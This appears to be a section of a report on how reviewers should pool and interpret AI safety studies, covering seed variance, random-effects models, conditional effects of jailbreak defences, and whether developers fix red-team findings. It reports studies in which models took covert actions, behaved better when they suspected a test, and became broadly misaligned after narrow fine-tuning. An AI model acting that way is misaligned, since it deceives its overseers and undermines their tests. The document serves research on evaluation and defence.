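Results can also vary when the requests and the judge stay the same. Fraser and colleagues studied how fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose, which can undo some of its safety fine-tuning, affects its refusals. They trained two small open models on two collections of harmless questions and answers, and repeated the training with different random seeds, which determine chance choices such as the order of the examples. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each of 150 saved versions fulfilled.

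In the most extreme case, that share was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. If a team trained one model with a new safeguard and one without, and got these two figures, they might report that the safeguard had cut harmful answers by nine percentage points, even though it had no effect.

Other details that researchers might not think worth reporting also mattered:

- Raising the temperature, which makes a model's wording more random, increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. The ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one Llama model might have found the reverse.
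- Further passes through the training data either increased harmfulness or left it at the same raised level. Earlier studies had disagreed about the direction.
- Harmfulness rose much less when the team replaced the human-written answers in the training data with answers the Llama model had written itself.

Fine-tuning on the human-written data made both open models considerably more harmful with every seed, so the direction of the effect is well supported even though its size is uncertain. GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI fine-tunes through its own service, became less harmful. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applies extra safeguards, but they couldn't see inside the service. OpenAI also flagged their account for political content during the experiment, and they finished it without ten of the 440 requests.

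These results come from small models and one benchmark, and the team describes the work as preliminary. Larger models may vary less, but until someone shows that, reviewers have reason to distrust small differences between models trained only once.

### Fixed effects, random effects and the spread between studies

If a group of studies meets both of the conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set, a reviewer can consider pooling them, and has to decide what the average is supposed to represent. A **fixed-effect** model normally assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, so that their results differ only by chance. The weighted average introduced earlier, with weights of 1/SE², belongs to this model. A **random-effects** model assumes that the true effects themselves differ from study to study, usually in the shape of a bell curve, and estimates the centre of that curve.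 The standard deviation of the curve is τ (tau), so its variance is τ², or tau-squared. The weights become

Wᵢ = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²)

The new term makes the weights more equal. In the earlier example, two studies found falls in ASR of 40 and 10 points, with standard errors of 10 and 5, and the fixed-effect average was 16. A common estimate of τ² for these studies is about 388, although two studies are far too few to estimate it well. Adding this term raises the average to about 24 because the less precise study now counts for almost as much as the other. Deeks and colleagues warn that if small studies exaggerate an effect, perhaps because those with disappointing results went unpublished, a random-effects model makes the error worse.

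*A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses* (Guddat, Grouven and colleagues, 2012) points out that the usual charts look the same for fixed-effect and random-effects models, although the models estimate different quantities. Reviewers don't always choose carefully between them. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* looks at 31 Cochrane reviews that did not use a random-effects model. In 26 of them, the results varied enough to suggest moderate or large differences between studies, and the reviewers did not justify their choice of model. Because they did not account for these differences, their margins of error were too narrow.

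The ten invented studies of one safety measure, from the discussion of selection bias, show how much this can matter. Their results have a mean of 20 points and a standard deviation of 16.7. Ignoring the error within each study, the standard error of the mean is 16.7/√10, or about 5.3. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is

20 ± 2.26 × 5.3, or about 8 to 32

where 2.26 comes from the t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of studies. It is easy to read this as the range of effects a developer can expect, but the interval describes only how precisely the ten studies locate the average.

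A **prediction interval** estimates where the true effect in a new, similar setting might fall. If M is the mean, SE(M) its standard error and t the same multiplier, the interval is

M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

With τ set to 16.7, this gives 20 ± 2.26 × 17.5, or about −20 to 60. The average effect is clearly positive, but in a new setting the measure could have no effect or even make attacks more successful.

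The ends of this interval shouldn't be taken literally. None of the ten studies found an increase in ASR, and ASR can't fall by 60 points if only half of all attacks succeed without the measure. The interval extends that far because the calculation assumes that effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Deeks and colleagues say that prediction intervals depend strongly on this assumption, and recommend using them only when there are about five or more studies and the funnel plot isn't lopsided.

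Ignoring the error within studies also makes τ too large, because some of the spread between studies is due to chance. If every study had a standard error of 10 points, τ² would be 16.7² − 10², or about 178, and τ would be 13.3. The confidence interval for the mean would not change, but the prediction interval would shrink to about −12 to 52. A fixed-effect model would give a confidence interval of 14 to 26 and would not show that the effects differ.

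Many reviews summarise the variation with **I²**, the percentage of the variability in results that comes from real differences between studies and not from chance:

I² = τ² / (τ² + SE²) × 100%

Here SE is a typical standard error within a study. In the example, I² is 178/(178 + 100), or 64%. If the studies had used many more prompts and found the same ten results with standard errors of 2, I² would be 99%, but the studies' true effects would differ only slightly more, with a τ of 16.5 instead of 13.3. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* makes the general point that I² is a proportion and doesn't show how widely the effects range. AI researchers can send thousands of prompts cheaply, so reviews of their studies will often have a very high I², even when the effects differ too little to matter.

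An estimate of τ can be very uncertain. With standard errors of 10, the 95% confidence interval for τ in the example runs from about 6 to 29 points. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* recommends reporting this interval as well, because a prediction interval doesn't show how uncertain τ is.

Some of the variation in results may come from reporting effects in percentage points. A safety measure that halves attack success lowers it by 40 points when it starts at 80%, but by only 5 points when it starts at 10%. Deeks and colleagues report that in medicine, relative effects tend to be more consistent than differences in percentage points, and they generally advise against pooling such differences. Their advice probably applies here too, because attack success rates without the safety measure vary greatly between AI models.

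### When to leave results unpooled

A random-effects model can't correct for different estimands or unreliable judges, because it treats all the variation as real differences in effect. When each study has its own bias, the average will be correct only if the overestimates and underestimates happen to balance, which Deeks and colleagues consider unlikely.

Whether studies are too different to combine depends on the question. Deeks and colleagues accept that averaging apples and oranges can make sense if the question is about fruit. A review could reasonably pool several methods of refusal training to learn whether it helps on average. It should not pool one-try rates with best-of-392 rates, because their average would not answer any question a developer or user would have. An average may also mislead when a measure helps in some studies and does harm in others.

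Reviewers can often pool part of the evidence. They might group studies by number of tries and type of judge, then average the results within each group that has enough studies. If the original teams saved the models' responses, reviewers could have one judge score them all, after checking that judge against human labels for each model. They should also compare the difference each study found between its protected and unprotected models, rather than the raw rates. Some of a judge's errors will cancel out in that comparison if it makes similar mistakes on both models.

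When no average makes sense, Cochrane EPOC's *synthesising results when meta analysis does not make sense* suggests reporting the range of effects, the interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the results) or a summary in plain language. It advises against both vote counting and describing the studies one at a time. McKenzie and Brennan add that reviewers should choose the method in their protocol, before they can see which summary looks best. For the ten studies, reviewers could write that the measure lowered attack success by 0 to 45 points, with the middle half of the results between 5 and 35. They could then look for features of the models or the attackers that might explain the wide range.

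## How should a review treat a measure that works only under some conditions?

A measure has a conditional effect if the size or direction of its effect depends on a stated condition. An effect modifier is the feature of the model, attacker or setting that changes the effect. For a defence around a language model, an obvious candidate is whether attackers can change their approach after seeing how the defence responds.

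### An average of two different effects

Suppose a defence lowers attack success by 40 percentage points against fixed attacks, which testers prepare in advance and don't change. Against attackers who adapt to the defence, it lowers attack success by only 5 points. One review team finds eight studies with fixed attacks and two with adaptive attackers. If all ten are equally precise, the pooled fall is

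(8 × 40 + 2 × 5) / 10 = 33 points

A second team finds the reverse mix, and its pooled fall is

(2 × 40 + 8 × 5) / 10 = 12 points

The defence is the same in both reviews. If w is the share of the weight given to studies with fixed attacks, the average is 5 + 35w, so it can range from 5 to 40 depending on what researchers chose to study. Fixed attacks take fewer resources to run, which will tend to increase w regardless of what real attackers do.

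In this example, the defence's effect is 40 points against some attackers and 5 against others, so neither average, 33 or 12, describes its effect against any attacker. Heterogeneity statistics would show that the effects differ, but they would be the same for both teams, because the two sets of results are equally spread out. Both teams would do better to report 40 and 5 separately, with the number of studies behind each.

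An effect can depend on a condition when measured on one scale but not on another. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 models against 19 attacks, with and without nine defences. The defences cut attack success by roughly a third to a half, with larger gains for models that were more vulnerable to begin with. Without any defence, attack success rates were below 3% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 but above 20% for DeepSeek-R1. Part of this pattern may come from measuring in percentage points. If reviewers compared proportional cuts instead, starting vulnerability might not be an effect modifier.

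### Safeguards that faced more than one attacker

The invented defence has real counterparts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training, using 100 harmful requests and repeating the main attacks three times. The table gives attack success rates for the bare model and two of the safeguards. One is a filter that blocks improbable-looking text, and the other is a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe.

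| | Fixed string added to every request | Search that recombines set phrases | Attacker model that rewrites its own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Text filter | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The filter stopped the fixed attack completely but had no measurable effect on the other two, whose prompts read like ordinary prose. A reviewer who saw only the first two columns would recommend the guard model, the only one of the seven safeguards that sharply cut the phrase search's success. But the guard model lowered the attacker model's success by only 3 points. The proportional cut also shrank, from 96% to about 13%, so different baseline success rates don't explain the smaller effect.

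The paper defends the guard model on the grounds that 81% of the attacker model's attempts failed against it, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The attacker model had about a thirtieth of the phrase search's budget, which probably explains why it did worse than the phrase search against the unguarded model, but can't explain why it did so much better against the guard.

A safeguard's effect also depends on the model it protects. One safeguard has the model answer several slightly altered copies of a prompt and then follows the majority. On one set of prompts, it cut the attack success rate for Vicuna from 76% to 54%. In the equivalent test on Llama 2, which refuses far more readily, the rate was 15% without the safeguard and 17% with it. The paper concludes that a figure for a set of safeguards doesn't transfer unless it is reported with the attacker and model used to produce it.

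### Training that holds until something changes

How well safety fine-tuning works can depend on what happens to the model afterwards, because customers' own fine-tuning can undo part of it. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the damage depends on how closely the safety examples resemble the customer's data. They trained some Llama 2 models on safety examples similar to the data used in later fine-tuning, and others on dissimilar examples.

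Immediately after safety training on 5,000 examples, the two kinds of 7B model were almost equally safe, with 7.0% and 6.7% of responses judged harmful. The team then trained them on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, with a few safety examples mixed in as an extra defence. The figures rose to 27.7% for the model with similar safety data and 17.3% for the other. Testing the models only before the Alpaca training would have shown almost no difference between them.

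Dissimilar data produced the safer model in 23 of the 24 comparisons on the 7B model. The exception was a test in which the team trained the models on 100 deliberately harmful examples with no extra defence. The consistent direction is more convincing than any single gap, because Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could shift this kind of rate by nine points.

In a second case, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. They called this spread of bad behaviour from one narrow area of training to many other areas **emergent misalignment**.

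Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open models ranging in size from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two random seeds. They counted a model as affected if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse on a test of 240 unfinished sentences. Two models were affected with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither.

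Their abstract gives the result as 17% of open models. That percentage depends on which models they tested, just as the 33 points depended on the mix of studies. Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, so testing more small models would have lowered the percentage, and testing more large ones would probably have raised it.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend early stopping, or ending training before misalignment appears, but this remedy also works only under some conditions. In five of the seven affected runs on insecure code, they found a saved version of the model that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned on the same test, and early stopping never prevented it at that level of task performance. Reviewers who cite the paper's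 conclusion that emergent misalignment "is preventable" should therefore specify the kind of training data.

A fix can also work only for prompts that don't resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent misalignment by training GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate was 25.0%. In a similar experiment with recipes, a model whose training data included poisonous fish dishes behaved badly 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but 0% of the time when the user was bored on a road trip.

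Dubiński and colleagues don't dismiss these fixes, which often reduced misbehaviour even when the prompt contained a cue. But a review that drew only on standard tests would wrongly report that mixing in harmless data eliminates emergent misalignment.

### When the model may recognise the test

A safety measure may work only during testing. Models sometimes recognize that they are being evaluated, and if they behave better as a result, the measure may look more effective in the laboratory than it is in use.

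The best-known case is a study of scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how Apollo Research, a testing organisation, worked with OpenAI to train its o3 and o4-mini models to cite and apply written rules against deception. The training used a narrow set of situations, and the team then ran 26 different tests to see whether its effects carried over to others. They counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They also counted how often a model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated.

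| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions being evaluated | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell by a factor of about 30, but o3 mentioned being tested more often. Apollo Research ran further experiments comparing o3's behavior with and without this reasoning, and found that thinking about being evaluated made the model less likely to act covertly. The team accepts that this could explain part of the improvement.

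The table puts a rough limit on how large that part is, provided the two rows describe the same tests. If training had changed only the responses in which o3 wrote about being evaluated, covert actions could have fallen by at most 4.5 points, but they fell by 12.6. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 points and the actual drop was 8.4. The awareness that the models expressed therefore can't account for the whole improvement.

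However, a model might recognise a test without writing so, and later work suggests that written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it has. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched six open models for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. They found one in every model, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did (correlation below 0.19). Part of that signal may reflect something other than awareness, since the test prompts and the real conversations also differed in subject and style.

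It is also hard to show that awareness causes good behaviour. Some researchers add a pattern associated with awareness to a model's internal activity and watch whether it behaves more safely. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes that this pattern may overlap with the one for refusing, in which case adding it would change refusals directly. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates models that suspect a test of their abilities from models that suspect a test of their safety. Both groups refuse more often than models that suspect no test, but this is a correlation, and it varies from prompt to prompt.

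A fair review would say that the training in the anti-scheming study greatly reduced covert actions in tests, but that its effect on a model that doesn't suspect a test is less certain. The problem seems to be growing. Between two checkpoints of an OpenAI training run that included no safety training, mentions of being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator has since declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

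### Comparing groups of studies

Reviewers have two standard ways to look for effect modifiers in studies that other people have already run. In a **subgroup analysis**, they sort the studies by a feature, such as the type of attacker, pool each group separately and compare the averages. In the invented example, suppose each study has a standard error of 10 points. The eight fixed-attack studies then have a mean of 40 with a standard error of 10/√8, or 3.5, and the two adaptive ones have a mean of 5 with a standard error of 10/√2, or 7.1. The difference between the groups is 35 points, and its 95% interval is

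35 ± 1.96 × √(3.5² + 7.1²), or about 19 to 51

This is good evidence that the two kinds of study give different results. However, the calculation assumes the true effect is the same within each group, and two studies are too few to check this.

A common mistake is to test each group of studies against zero and then compare which results are statistically significant. If the eight studies had averaged 15 points and the two had averaged 12, only the first average would be significant. A careless reviewer would conclude that the defence works against fixed attacks but not against adaptive ones. But the difference between the averages is 3 points, with a margin of error of 15 points, which is too uncertain to support that conclusion.

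**Meta-regression** does the same job with an equation and can handle features that come in degrees, such as model size. In its simplest form, for study i,

effectᵢ = b₀ + b₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where xᵢ is the feature, b₁ is the change in effect for each unit of it, uᵢ is real variation that the feature doesn't explain, and eᵢ is chance error. If x is 0 for fixed attacks and 1 for adaptive ones, the ten studies give b₀ = 40 and b₁ = −35.

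Few AI safety measures have enough comparable studies for this to work well. Schreiber and Goldstein ran every test in their analysis of model size themselves, but still had too few models to estimate the relationship precisely. Across 13 models, they found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of its emergent misalignment. The usual 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.89, so the link could be weak or very strong. The correlation also depends mostly on a few very large models, and the size they used for GPT-4o is an outside estimate. Size is clearly not the only factor, since one version of DeepSeek-V3.1 was affected twice as badly as another with the same number of parameters.

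The shortage of studies is a bigger problem because reviewers can test so many features. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and lists 13 ways in which the instructions to testers vary, including length, examples and time limits. Suppose none of the 13 has any effect and a reviewer tests each one at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. A regression with nine features and a constant will fit ten studies perfectly, whatever their results.

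Confounding is harder to fix, because extra studies don't necessarily help. Suppose all eight fixed-attack studies counted a response as harmful whenever it lacked a refusal phrase, while both adaptive studies had people read the responses. The attacker and judge columns would then be identical, and reviewers would have no way to calculate whether the attacker or the judge caused the 35-point difference. Real reviews seldom have such perfect overlap, but teams that build adaptive attacks may well also choose newer models and stricter judges, so these features will often be correlated.

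### Changing the condition inside one experiment

An experimenter can avoid much of this by changing one condition and holding the rest constant. Dubiński and colleagues asked the same trained model the same questions with and without the formatting instruction, so the difference between 0.4% and 25.0% can't come from a different judge or a different model. In a review, the same two figures might come from two papers by different laboratories, and many other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

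Feffer, Qian and colleagues ran an experiment that provides both kinds of evidence. They rewrote the instructions from each of five real red-teaming exercises for three types of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the team sent every attack to five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 were usable.

The team assigned the type of harm and the level of detail, so that comparison is a proper experiment. Overall, detail made little difference: 18.3% of attacks succeeded with the vaguest instructions, 16.1% with the middle level and 17.3% with the most specific. But the type of harm modified the effect of detail. Between the vaguest and the most specific instructions, success fell from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm and rose from 20.7% to 22.7% for psychological harm. These results therefore don't give red teams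 a single rule for how detailed instructions should be.

The team didn't assign the other features. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when they included a definition of harm (15.1% against 18.7%). But whether a version had examples depended entirely on which of the five original texts it came from. As Feffer and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is therefore between five documents that differ in many other ways, even though it draws on more than 20,000 attacks. Such comparisons can be fragile. For example, attacks succeeded more often with long instructions than with short ones in the raw figures (19.2% against 18.0%), but less often after statistical adjustment for the other features.

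The results of a single experiment are also conditional on everything it holds constant. The layered-safeguards study used two small open models, and its guard model might perform better or worse with a larger model. Shen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, combining 49 models, 19 attacks and nine defences under common rules, and found that no defence was best in every respect. But they used one small model to write the adversarial prompts, and a stronger one might have changed how the defences ranked.

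If several teams have each tested a measure under two conditions, reviewers should first calculate the difference between the conditions within each study, then pool those differences. Suppose one team found that a defence lost 30 points against adaptive attackers and another found that it lost 40. The average loss of 35 points does not come from the teams using different judges or models, though those choices may still affect how large the loss is. A reviewer can learn more from three studies like these than from ten that each tested only one condition.

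### Should the worst condition decide?

Once a review has a separate effect for each condition, someone still has to decide whether to use the measure. One option is a weighted average,

overall effect = Σ(q × E)

where E is the effect in each condition and q is how often that condition occurs in use. The weights should come from the place where the developer will use the measure. The number of studies is irrelevant to them. If 90% of the attacks on a chatbot are fixed and 10% are adaptive, the invented defence is worth 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 5, or 36.5 points. The other option is to judge the measure by its smallest effect, which is 5 points.

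Averaging a measure's effect across conditions is reasonable when nobody chooses the conditions to defeat the measure and the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. People who ask a chatbot for insults in several languages don't choose the language to defeat the filter, and a developer who wants fewer insulting answers overall should weight each language by its traffic.

The case for judging a measure by its worst condition is that attackers choose how to attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* makes this point about the engineering of backup systems, where the standard theory assumes a fixed pattern of demands. An attacker, unlike a storm, will look for the one fault that two backup generators share. The defence itself therefore changes how much weight each type of attack should get. If fixed attacks stop working and attackers respond until 60% of attacks are adaptive, the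 same defence is worth 19 points instead of the 36.5 the developer originally estimated.

Severity can shift the verdict in the same direction. Suppose fixed attacks are still 90% of the total, but a successful adaptive attack does 100 times as much damage as a successful fixed one, perhaps because only determined people pursue the most dangerous information. Weighting each condition by its share of the potential damage lowers the average to about 8 points. For the gravest harms, the two options therefore give nearly the same result, and using the worst condition is a sensible shortcut when nobody can estimate the weights.

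Judging a measure by its worst result can make it look worse than it is, because of noise. If a measure truly lowers attack success by 20 points in each of ten conditions, and each estimate has a standard error of 10, the lowest estimate will average around 5 points by chance alone. A reviewer should therefore want a fresh test of the worst condition before condemning the measure. Judging by the worst result can also make a measure look better than it is, because the worst condition tested may be much milder than the worst one possible. The attacker model that got past the guard in 19% of attempts had a small budget, and one with a larger budget might have succeeded more often.

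Neither rule is needed when the developer controls the condition. A company that fine-tunes a small model on code needs to know the effect for models and data like its own, rather than an average over models of every size or the result from the largest. It can look that up if the review reports effects by condition. For test awareness, the condition of interest is also known in advance. Developers want to know how a model behaves when it believes its actions are real, so a review shouldn't count good behaviour in responses where the model suspected a test towards its verdict, however many there are.

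## What should a review say when the conditions for success were not met?

Sometimes no study has tested a measure under a developer's conditions, so the developer can't look up how well the measure works under them. Red-teaming is especially prone to this problem because it tests the model without changing it. Its supporters therefore tend to defend the conditional claim that red-teaming reduces harm if the developer fixes what it finds.

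Suppose a reviewer finds ten red-teaming exercises. In each one, the testers found serious flaws, the developer fixed none of them, and the released system was as harmful as it would have been without the exercise. The reviewer can conclude that red-teaming, as those developers practised it, did not help. But these cases don't show whether red-teaming helps when developers fix the flaws it finds.

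### Why an unmet condition confirms nothing

In elementary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Under that rule, "if the developer fixes the findings, harm falls" is true of all ten developers, and so is "if the developer fixes the findings, harm doubles". The rule is useful in mathematics, but a reviewer who relied on it could confirm any claim about the effect of fixing findings by collecting developers who fixed nothing.

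Supporters of red-teaming mean something stronger, which is that harm would be lower with the fixes than without them. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that fixing the findings lowers the rate of harmful responses by 30 percentage points, and H₀ the hypothesis that it does nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives

odds of H₁ after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | H₁) / P(evidence | H₀)

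where P(evidence | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. Since no developer fixed anything, both hypotheses predict the same unchanged rates. The fraction equals 1 and the odds stay where they were, whether the reviewer has ten such cases or a thousand.

Why engineers left the flaws unfixed can matter, though. If they gave up after months of repairs because none worked, that is unfavourable evidence about fixing, but if they ran out of time before the launch, it isn't. A review should give the reason if it is known.

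### Four findings to keep apart

A reviewer who wants to judge the claim can record one of four findings for each exercise.

| Finding | Does fixing what testers find reduce harm? | Did red-teaming help in this case? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition met, effect seen | Evidence that it does | Yes |
| Condition met, no effect | Evidence that it doesn't | No |
| Condition not met | No evidence either way | Probably not, but someone has to check the outcome |
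| Condition not reported | No evidence until someone learns what the developer did | Depends on the outcome, if anyone measured it |

A case belongs in one of the first two rows only if it has a measured outcome and a fair comparison. OpenAI's repair of its image generators after red-teaming meets the condition, but it belongs in neither row yet because the company gave no figure for how much the risk fell.

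A hypothetical review covers 20 red-teaming exercises. In four, the developer fixed the flaws that testers found and harm fell. In one, the developer fixed them and harm stayed the same. In six, the developer fixed nothing, and the reports on the other nine don't mention fixes. One reviewer counts the last 15 cases as failures and reports that red-teaming works 20% of the time (4/20). Another counts them as successes, reasoning that the testers found flaws and that nothing in those cases is evidence against fixing them, and reports 95% (19/20).

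Only five of the 20 cases test the claim, and four of them support it. That is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 38% to 96% by Wilson's formula, so the reviewer can't say much about how reliably fixes work. It would be more useful to report that five developers met the condition, six didn't, and nobody knows about the other nine.

Merging the last two rows also distorts the estimate of how often developers follow up. Of the 11 developers whose response is known, five (45%) fixed the problems found. Across all 20, the true share is 25% if none of the nine silent developers did so and 70% if all of them did. A reviewer who treats silence as neglect will report the 25% as a measured rate. Developers who made repairs have a reason to mention them, which suggests that the true share is in the lower part of the range, but some don't disclose repairs for security reasons.

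### Three developers in ten

Suppose that fixing the findings lowers the rate of harmful responses by 30 points, that ignoring them does nothing, and that 3 of 10 developers fix them. The average effect of red-teaming is

(3 × 30 + 7 × 0) / 10 = 9 points

The 9-point figure is useful even though none of the ten developers gets a fall of that size. A government considering whether to require red-teaming, without requiring fixes, should expect an average fall of about 9 points across developers like these. The 30-point figure is more relevant to a company that has already set aside the staff and money for repairs.

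Medical researchers make the same distinction in drug trials, where some patients never take the pills. The **effect of assignment**, or intention-to-treat effect, is the difference in outcomes between everyone assigned to the drug and everyone assigned to the alternative, whatever they did afterwards. The **effect of the measure as carried out** is the effect of taking the drug as intended. Here, the effect of assignment is the 9 points from being told to red-team, and the effect of the measure as carried out is the 30 points from red-teaming and then fixing the findings.

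It is tempting to get from one to the other by dividing, since 9/0.3 = 30. Let s be the share of developers who fix their findings, F the effect of red-teaming on those developers and N its effect on the rest. Then

effect of assignment = s × F + (1 − s) × N

Dividing the left-hand side by s to get F assumes that N is zero and that the left-hand side is a causal effect.

Random assignment is one case where dividing the average effect by the share of developers who fix what red-teaming finds gives the effect for those developers. Suppose a coin decides which developers have to red-team, and the 30% who would fix what it finds are careful in other ways too. Without red-teaming, 36% of the careful developers' systems' responses to a set of hostile prompts would be harmful, compared with 56% for the others, so the average is 0.3 × 36 + 0.7 × 56 = 50%. With red-teaming, the careful developers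 drop to 6% and the others stay at 56%, so the average is 41%. Dividing the 9-point difference by 0.3 gives 30 points, which matches the careful developers' drop from 36% to 6%. This works because chance puts about the same share of careful developers in both groups, at least if the groups are large, even though nobody can identify them in the group that didn't red-team.

A reviewer who ignored the control group and compared developers who fixed their findings with those who didn't would find a difference of 56 − 6 = 50 points. Twenty of those points come from the developers' general carefulness rather than the fixes.

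Dividing doesn't remove this problem when developers decide for themselves whether to red-team. If the volunteers' rate would have been 6 points lower than the comparison group's anyway, the observed difference is 15 points instead of 9, and dividing it by 0.3 gives 50 again. Division has turned the 6-point error into a 20-point one. It inflates chance error in the same way, so a standard error of 4 points on the average becomes about 13.

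The other assumption is that red-teaming has no effect when the developer ignores the findings. It could do harm, for example if a company drops its other checks because it has done red-teaming. If that raised the rate by 5 points at the seven companies that fixed nothing, the effect of assignment would be 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 points, and the division would give about 18. Red-teaming could also help without any repairs to the model, because a worried company might monitor its customers' use more closely. If that lowered the rate by 5 points, the division would give about 42. The effect on developers who fixed the problems found is 30 points in both cases.

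Even if the 30-point reduction is correct, it describes only the three developers who chose to fix the flaws that were found. The other seven may not have fixed theirs because those flaws were harder to repair, so a law that forced all ten to act wouldn't necessarily lower the average by 30 points.

### How often do developers fix what testers find?

For most published exercises on well-known models, a review should say "condition not reported". This applies to many of the six cases that Feffer and colleagues studied. Details of the repairs were often missing when the model was already public, and there is no standard for reporting improvements. Some of the remedies were concrete proposals for retraining and others were purely conceptual, and a reviewer should not count either kind as a fix.

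They also suggest why exercises seldom lead to drastic action. Internal testers may never recommend blocking a release because it conflicts with their interests, while outside testers may recommend it but usually lack the power to enforce it.

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. Eleven described exercises that began after the software had been built, and four described exercises just before release. When testers report a basic flaw that late, fixing it means expensive rework and a delayed launch.

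One interviewee had tested weather prediction software. His team got in through a back door and paused the sensors connected to the AI system. The team's fake disaster reports at first amused managers, who considered using them for publicity but later ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the defenders. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture. Another interviewee said his boss had hinted by the fifth day of testing that letting the defenders win would avoid trouble.

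Other interviewees described an ordinary process for getting problems fixed. One wrote up his results and sent suggested improvements to the relevant departments, and another's team identified where and how to fix each problem. But Ren and colleagues didn't set out to count fixes, and they recruited interviewees partly through social media and personal referrals. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, and several were university researchers. The interviews are good evidence that managers sometimes obstruct follow-up, but only weak evidence of how often this happens.

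Security companies do have counts, but from a different kind of testing. In a penetration test, or pentest, a customer pays experts to break into its systems. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 pentests by Cobalt, a company that sells them. Customers had resolved 38% of the high-risk findings in tests of AI and language-model applications, the lowest rate for any type of test. The typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings overall.

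The AI figure was 21% a year earlier. According to SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025), the rates then were 68% for cloud systems and over 75% for APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. Companies may be getting better at fixing AI flaws, but Cobalt's customers may also have changed between the two reports.

These percentages can't replace the example's 3 in 10. They are percentages of findings, so 38% could mean that 38% of customers fixed everything or that every customer fixed 38% of its findings. The customers are mostly companies that use AI in their products, not the developers of the most advanced models. Cobalt also benefits if readers conclude they need more testing. Still, the figures make it hard to assume that a serious flaw gets fixed once someone has reported it.

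In a longer-running cybersecurity example, the US Department of Defense's inspector general found in 2012 that parts of the department were not effectively correcting weaknesses found by its cyber red teams. The department agreed with every recommendation and promised to act. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) found that they still weren't correcting these weaknesses consistently. Some had not assessed how a weakness affected their mission, prioritised funding, or passed the red team's report to the people who needed it. No organisation was responsible for ensuring follow-up. In response to the audit, one command sent evidence of its efforts on 19 of the 41 vulnerabilities identified in the report.

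A reviewer who had read only the department's 2012 reply might have recorded the condition as met. The later audit shows why a reviewer should list a promised fix as "not reported" until someone has checked that it was made.

### A wrong theory or an unfinished job

Medical researchers call the effect of a treatment under favourable conditions its **efficacy** and its effect in ordinary practice its **effectiveness**. A vaccine that has to stay frozen may protect nearly everyone in a well-equipped trial but far fewer people in districts where freezers break down. In the example of the ten developers, 30 points is close to a measure of efficacy, and 9 points is close to a measure of effectiveness. Both figures are correct, and a review that reports only one will mislead some readers.

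When a measure has disappointing results, evaluators ask whether the theory behind it was wrong or whether people failed to carry it out. If developers fixed every flaw and their systems were just as harmful as before, the theory was wrong, at least for those flaws and fixes, and there is reason to look for a different measure. If nobody fixed anything, the theory is still untested, and there is reason to find out what stopped people.

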